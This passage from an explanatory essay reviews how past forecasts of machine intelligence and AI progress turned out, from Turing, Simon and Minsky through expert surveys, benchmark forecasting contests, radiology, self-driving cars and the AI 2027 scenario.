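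This explanation fits the evidence on trend extrapolation, but Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious". Forecasts about information technologies may also have passed their grading rule more easily, because a company can sell a new sensor or program long before an army could field a new kind of tank. If Albright is right, the advantage applies only to forecasts that require further progress in something already improving steadily, not to everything that involves a computer. Kurzweil knew the trends in computing well, but Luu argues that he went wrong by assuming the same accelerating growth in almost every field he considered, including some where growth was slow or about to stop.

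## Forecasts of machine intelligence from 1950 to 2012

Kahn and Wiener could predict widespread business computing because computers were already getting cheaper every year. Anyone predicting human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, had no such trend to extend, because nobody could measure how far machines were from that level. Several of the field's founders still predicted when it would arrive. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser found the original sources for many of these forecasts and read them in context. The table lists the best-known ones, along with two from outside his main period.

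| Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A machine can fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | 2014 to 2025, depending on the rules |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | A machine reaches the level of Newton and designs better machines | 1978 | Missed |
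| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation, or by about 1997 | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far surpasses the cleverest person | About 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers match the brain's processing power | The 2020s | About right, if his estimate for the brain is |

### Turing's five-minute test

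Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. He believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would pick correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. This was only a forecast, and *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the test itself was stricter. Turing first described the game with a man pretending to be a woman, and he asked whether the machine would fool the interrogator as often as the man did.

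Turing expected a computer to need about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, to play the imitation game well. This was roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using, and about as much memory as a good home computer had in 2000. He was right about the hardware people would have, but nobody in 2000 knew how to make it hold a convincing conversation. Llama-3.1-405B, which later did well at the game, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing expected.

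When Turing's forecast came true depends on the grader. In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad grammar and limited knowledge. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon, which gave Turing until 2015. A grader who accepts Goostman would therefore count the forecast as a success. One who thinks the disguise made the game too easy would wait for language models, programs that learn to produce text from statistical patterns in a huge amount of writing.

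Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a series of experiments with these models. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they reported that the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. In a more controlled experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), GPT-4 passed in 54% of games and people in 67%. Both experiments used a simpler format, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human.

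In 2025, researchers returned to Turing's format, with a person and a machine in every game. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama 56% of the time when the researchers told the models to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. All four results exceed the 30% that Turing's forecast required, but only the first two meet the stricter standard of doing as well as a person.

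*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that earlier experiments of this kind tested only a very simple version of the game, in which people do badly. It adds that a perfect imitation should score 50%, because a machine cannot be more human than a human. A score of 73% suggests that the interrogators had a mistaken idea of how people write. They also judged ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to be the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than the far more capable GPT-4o (21%). The game seems to measure style at least as much as intelligence. Bergen says the successful models won partly by making human mistakes, a tactic Turing foresaw when he wrote that a machine would get sums wrong on purpose to avoid being identified.

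In the same passage, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This had not happened by 2000, when many people would still have disputed that machines think.

### Dates from the founders of AI

In a 1957 talk, Simon presented several forecasts that he and Newell had made. They expected that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, would discover and prove an important theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost forty years after the talk. In 1996, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, although people had chosen the problem for it. The music forecast is hard to grade because the answer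 depends on which critics one asks.

Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People who quote it usually leave out the rest of the passage, in which he used the economic principle of comparative advantage to work out which jobs people would still have. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or dig two trenches, and a person can process five invoices or dig one trench. The machine is better at both. But digging a trench means 50 fewer invoices processed if the machine does it, and only five fewer if the person does, so if machines are scarce, the person should dig. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some unusual kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services.

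Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI. The passage shows that he was not predicting mass unemployment. But it does not weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do, because comparative advantage would still apply even if machines were better than people at everything. His claim about machines had proved badly wrong by 1980, though his list of jobs that people would keep has held up much better.

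Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, moved his forecasts later as time passed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years, if people built one in the next century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost between about $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994. His date had slipped 16 years in eight, as the expected date of fusion power later did. Good was unusual in giving ranges, which is better than giving a single year, but the ranges all ended too soon.

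In 1961 Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said cautiously that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within the lifetime of his contemporaries. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is thirty years, that should have happened by 1997, and it had not.

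A third forecast, more famous than the other two, appeared in November 1970, when Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, although Muehlhauser could not find a copy. The article's author, Brad Darrach, was a careless reporter. He called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

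Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take "four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his earlier views as more cautious than they were. The Life quotation is too doubtful to count against him, but his 1967 forecast is authentic and did not come true.

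### Computer scientists who disagreed

The founders' forecasts were not typical of the field. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or something close to it. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Answer | Share | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 |
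| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The first group was wrong, and the second probably was too, since few people would say that a computer had the intelligence of an adult by 2022. The largest group has not been wrong so far. The respondents apparently did not say how confident they were, so their answers cannot be given a Brier score. Someone who chose the middle answer may have thought the last one nearly as likely.

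Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, attended the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College where AI research began. At a panel discussion in 1961, he accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain, but said that a programmer would first need an exact description of the brain, which nobody had. Pattern recognition, judgement and insight were proving especially difficult to program. Shannon suspected that they would require a new type of computer, in which large groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job. Modern neural networks run on digital hardware, but they resemble this design because what they have learned is spread over many numbers.

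In 1963 Shannon expected the next ten or twenty years to bring "remarkable advances" in programs that used rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Unlike Simon and Minsky, he said which methods he expected to improve and what was still missing.

John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, was on the same panel. McCarthy told him that his picture of computers was static and almost completely false. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be programmed to read printed letters faster than a person. He even thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, was not persuaded. "These are nice bets," he replied, "but how long do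 we have to wait?" A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

Other skeptics may have left no record. Most early AI papers include no forecast of when human-level AI might arrive, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write about it than enthusiasts did. If so, a collection of published dates would make the field look more optimistic than it was.

### What Dreyfus got right

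The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early criticism of AI research, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for RAND in 1965. Most AI programs of the time manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that people often don't think that way. A good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, without checking every move, and a listener uses the situation to tell which meaning of a word the speaker intends. He also noticed that work on translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had tended to succeed quickly at first and then stall.

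Muehlhauser expected to find a poor argument in Dreyfus's report, but after reading it he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers seldom answered these criticisms, and sometimes misrepresented them when they did. Muehlhauser admits that he read the report knowing what happened over the next fifty years, and that he can't know how he would have judged it in 1965.

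Dreyfus was less reliable about what computers could ever do. He often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when, as other passages show, he meant one programmed by the methods of the day. He doubted that searching through possible moves would be enough to play chess well, but a chess program beat him in 1967, and Deep Blue later beat Kasparov mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second. Language models now translate well and usually handle ambiguous words correctly. They learned this from examples instead of programmers' rules, which supports his criticism of the old method but not his broader wording. Like Newcomb on flying machines, he found a real fault in existing designs and sometimes wrote as if it applied to every possible design.

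### Why early successes misled people

The optimists had real results. By 1956 Newell and Simon had a program that proved theorems from a famous logic textbook, and other researchers had programs that played checkers and chess. Many early researchers believed that chess required the essence of human thought, and that a machine that mastered it would have most of what it needed for everything else. A historian and an AI researcher later wrote that someone should have noticed that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

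Fortune magazine named this mistake the "first-step fallacy" in a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes. A simple system that works may not be the first step towards an intelligent machine, just as climbing a tree is not the first step towards the Moon. One reason is that the number of possible plans grows so fast as the choices at each step increase. A program that plans eight steps ahead in a toy world with three choices at each step has 6,561 plans to consider (3⁸). With 30 choices at each step, it has about 656 billion (30⁸), which is 100 million times as many, so doubling the computer's speed hardly helps.

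Chess and logic also have exact rules and a clear goal, so a programmer can write down everything that matters, which nobody can do for ordinary life. A small child can recognize a cup from any angle and knows that the milk will spill if the cup tips over. People do these tasks without effort and can't explain how, which made it easy to assume that the tasks were simple. Shannon had already listed pattern recognition among the hard problems in 1961, but the researchers who predicted early dates mostly judged progress by problems people find difficult.

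In a 1973 report on AI research, the British mathematician James Lighthill made the growth in the number of possibilities a program had to consider a central part of his argument. The British government then stopped funding AI research at all but two universities. American military funding fell at about the same time. Histories of AI often call this period the first "AI winter", although the computer scientist Nils Nilsson remembered the years from 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

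Much of that boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists to a narrow problem. One called R1 worked out which parts customers of the computer maker DEC needed for their orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products, although people often describe the decade as the second time that researchers promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three individual predictions of anything like human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and none of the three had much to do with expert systems. Researchers were wary, and introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a conference in 1984, near the peak of the boom, to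 warn each other about what might follow. The collapse of the market for expert systems is therefore evidence about forecasts of commercial use, not about forecasts of human-level AI.

### Moravec's comparison with the brain

All three of those predictions came from comparing computers with the brain. Two were by Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz. Moravec gave his fullest version of the argument in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood roughly what it computes:

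- The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to do this for one point, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec extended the trend in computer speed and projected that cheap machines would match the computing power of the human brain in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil based his own forecast dates on a similar comparison between computers and the brain.

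The method can tolerate large errors. If computer power doubles every 18 months, underestimating the power needed by a factor of ten makes the forecast date only five years too early, and underestimating it by a factor of 1,000 makes the date 15 years too early. The method also helps explain the disappointments of the 1960s and 1970s. AI researchers' computers then carried out around a million instructions a second at best, a thousandth of what Moravec thought was needed to match the retina alone. Such a machine could prove theorems but was far too slow to see as well as a person.

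Moravec's hardware forecast looks good. In 2025 a graphics card that cost about $2,000 could do roughly 100 trillion simple calculations a second. The comparison is loose, because a calculation on a graphics card is not the same as one of the instructions in his forecast, and other estimates of the brain's processing power differ from his by factors of thousands.

Owning such a card is not enough to have a human-level machine. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do what an adult brain does, but a program must first acquire its abilities. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train Llama-3.1-405B, which would have taken about 12,000 years at 100 trillion calculations a second. A forecaster who considered only the computing needed to run a finished mind would have missed most of what developers turned out to need. Moravec also expected software to improve as researchers got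 faster machines, which has happened.

### Ninety-five predictions compared

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, and the predictions current in 2012 looked much like those that had already failed.

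Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to benefit them, and found no sign of it among forecasters in general. If it were true, older forecasters would name nearer dates, close to the end of their own expected lives. Minsky, however, did expect that machines might overtake people within his lifetime.

The lack of a difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions fits Wise's finding that expertise did little to improve the accuracy of older technology predictions. It could also mean that non-experts were repeating dates they had heard from experts. An obvious explanation for the cluster at 15 to 25 years is that forecasters choose dates soon enough to interest an audience but late enough that few people will check. The cluster could also result from which predictions are published and repeated, since people who expect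 human-level AI in 200 years have little reason to publish a date, and those who expect it in two years will not be quoted for long.

Muehlhauser thinks the sample is too narrow to support strong conclusions. He sorted the 65 forecasts in a later version of the collection by who made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from a close group of futurists who got to know each other in the 1990s, many through two mailing lists. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser counts 29 remaining forecasts, but the right number is probably 19, which brings the total to 65 and agrees with his statement that the three named groups made about 70% of the forecasts.

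The people who compiled the original collection were working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one of the institute's founders was in the group of futurists. They collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser suspects that people who knew more machine learning researchers might have collected quite different ones.

Kruel's interviews also make up about a third of the 65 forecasts, so the collection reflects opinion in 2011 and 2012 more than opinion over sixty years. Because Kruel asked everyone roughly the same questions, his series is closer to a small survey, like the larger ones researchers ran after 2012. Any respondent who gave the usual answer of 15 to 25 years named a date between 2026 and 2037, so most of those dates have not yet passed.

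## Forecasts of AI made since 2012 that can now be checked

Since 2012 people have also made narrower forecasts about AI with deadlines only a few years away, and many of those deadlines have passed. Some are about how well a program will do on a test, and others are about what people will use AI for, such as driving taxis or reading X-rays. People who follow the subject often say that AI passes tests earlier than expected but its use spreads later than expected.

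### Go and the MATH contest

In 2014 Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would beat the best human players. He said maybe ten years, and added that he did not like to make predictions. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Ten years was a reasonable guess for the methods of 2014, but AlphaGo combined those methods with large neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

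Coulom was answering a journalist's question. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, tried a more careful method. He paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing systems. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

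| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

In August 2021, the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. It passed 50% in less than a year. The results on both MATH and MMLU were far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely.

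The 50.3% score came out on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast for 2022 would have looked much better, but the forecast for 2025 would have been almost as wrong. The contest's software also stopped forecasters from entering very wide ranges, but that can't fully explain the error either. Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group that Steinhardt had paid separately, faced no such limit, and the score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

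A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested that the forecasters could have used other new benchmarks as a reference class. On one such benchmark, LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This is only one example, chosen in hindsight, but it shows that a jump this large had happened before.

Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers would have done even worse, though his evidence was mostly anecdotal. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

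Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score that month was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was slightly above his median for that benchmark. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, did about as well as his. The Hypermind forecasters again gave a high MMLU score far too low a probability. Steinhardt acknowledges that he was grading himself on two questions, but the results suggest that some forecasters had learned from the surprise of 2022.

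### A mathematics olympiad and a hard coding test

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions of all kinds. By 2025 the institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probabilities the two groups gave to what happened in AI.

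| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

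The four outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones, because language models improved faster than people expected, and this raised the score on every test that could be answered in writing.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend.

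Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a fixed panel of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming competitions. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test, the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

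The experts probably underestimated progress, but the test had too few problems to show by how much. The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from a set of only 15 hard problems, as a commenter on the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Four earlier models had solved one each, and between them they had solved three different problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty.

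### A survey with two kinds of question

More than 400 people forecast AI's progress during 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. They were unusually confident about AI, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts with the results.

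| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
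| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five forecasts of test results were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. These forecasters predicted test results much more accurately than those of 2021 and 2022 did. They had seen several years of rapid progress by then. They had also answered a survey advertised by a website about AI, so they followed the subject more closely than most.

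The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been impossible to meet. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems. It found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, so a model that had not seen the problems in training could score at most about 84%. But Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training.

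The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most about $19 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's models met the standard for a higher rating in all three categories. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

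### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It publishes the year by which the combined answers give a 50% chance of reaching it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, reports the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

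| Survey | Answers analysed | 50% year, all tasks | 50% year, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18, which moved the forecast date 19 years earlier. The forecast date for fusion power, by contrast, moved later as time passed. Most of the change in the AI forecast came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between them, which is the obvious explanation, although the survey results are not proof of it.

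The last two columns are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the 2024 survey it was 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models, attributes the gap to the question about occupations requiring machines to be in use as well as capable. But respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. They may have pictured particular jobs, such as surgeon or nurse, when they read about occupations, and something more abstract when they read about tasks.

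The form of the question also affects the answers. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would reach this level within a fixed number of years, and others named the year by which the probability would be 10%, 50% or 90%. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues used both forms in a separate 2019 survey and found that people who named years gave waits 57% shorter (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). If the people giving probabilities expected to wait 40 years, those naming years would expect to wait about 17 for the same milestone.

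Zhang and colleagues also set an easier target than AI Impacts did. They asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. The responses gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, two years later than the date Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 answers, 2058. Researchers apparently did not pay close attention to how demanding the definition was.

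For these reasons, a single year gives a false impression of precision. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes a range instead. It combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The latest survey also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. It found respondents through papers at leading conferences and in one journal. The companies that build the most advanced models now publish less there, so their staff are probably underrepresented. The answers were more than 18 months old at publication.

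### Milestones that came early or late

We can't yet check a forecast for 2042, but the same surveys also covered smaller achievements that were expected sooner. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to translate languages as well as an amateur by 2024, write a good school history essay by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027. AI reached the translation milestone roughly on time and the essay milestone about three years early.

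*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that researchers surveyed in the summer of 2022 still thought AI was years away from writing such an essay or answering easily searched questions better than an expert. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. At first it was not clearly better than an expert at answering those questions, because it often stated false things with confidence.

Forecasts about physical work, by contrast, were too optimistic. In 2016 the median researcher expected that in less than six years a robot would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant. No robot could do so in 2022.

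The researchers surveyed often changed their forecasts for single milestones without changing their general view. According to Zhang and colleagues, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey, while the equivalent date for human-level AI hardly changed.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, found at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) by itself. AI probably reached this milestone early. Fine-tuning a language model is one of the tasks in RE-Bench, where the best AI matched human experts overall by the end of 2025. However, RE-Bench provides working starter code, which makes it easier than the milestone.

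### Radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

His first deadline passed in 2021. Someone who began five years of training in 2016 against his advice would have finished that year and found plenty of work. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

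By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, and the Mayo Clinic was using hundreds of AI models. But most products answer one narrow question, such as whether a scan shows a stroke. Radiologists also spend much of their day on work other than reading scans, including talking to doctors and patients and deciding which scan to order. And when scans take less time to read, doctors can order more of them.

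Hinton told the newspaper that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his claim about performance. But his advice about training also depended on the claim that hospitals would need fewer radiologists once software could read images well, and that had not happened by 2025.

### Self-driving cars

Carmakers and technology companies made many dated promises about self-driving cars, and most of the dates have passed.

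| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | First driverless taxi service open to the public in 2020, in part of Phoenix |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving company in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
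| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First Tesla robotaxis in 2025, a small number with a safety monitor on board |

Brin's date for the first service was about three years too early, which is not a bad result. Forecasts of how many people would use the cars were much less accurate. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, provided about 14 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Uber arranged more than 11 billion trips worldwide in 2024, roughly 800 times Waymo's 2025 total.

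Driverless taxis spread slowly partly because each new city needs maps, permits, depots and a fleet of expensive cars. The cars must also handle rare events, so one that copes with 99.9% of situations may perform impressively in a demonstration and still be unfit to carry passengers without a driver. A language model can be useful while making far more mistakes, because a person can check its answer before acting on it.

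All four promises came from people with a commercial interest in making them. Carmakers wanted investors and engineers to believe they were close to success, so their statements may be a poor guide to what disinterested experts expected.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and well-known skeptic, is one of the few critics of AI who have written down predictions that could prove them wrong. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded it on his website every New Year's Day since. Many entries say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year. For example, he expects no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. Such a prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so slow progress gives him a good record even if his dates are far off. Checking their accuracy would also require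 knowing when he does expect each event, and he gives that date for only some entries.

### Scenarios graded by their authors

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, and the age of AI assistants to begin in 2026. Both came early. In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that had ranked in the top 10% of players in an online Diplomacy league, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. The story also gives a large role to AI propaganda and censorship, which seem to have mattered less so far than he expected.

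Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a more detailed scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and then speeds up AI research until machines far surpass people. When the authors graded their forecasts for 2025, they found that the quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event set two years after the scenario's start would happen after about three years (24 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months).

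They later revised the figure upwards. In November 2026 their organization, the AI Futures Project, published an update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. The update is a new forecast, not a result. The most important claims in AI 2027 are about what happens after AI takes over AI research, and grading its predictions of benchmark scores and revenue for 2025 does not test them.

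These authors graded their own forecasts, as did most of the people in this section who published forecasts under their own names. Like Kurzweil, they could interpret their predictions generously. State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It counted this as correct after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first in a ranking for building websites. The wording allows that, but a reader might have expected a lead in a general ranking, which the report notes the model did not have.

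People who grade their own forecasts can also be hard on themselves. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of news about AI proving theorems, the author decided the prediction had failed, but then checked and found the answer was less clear.

### METR's time horizon

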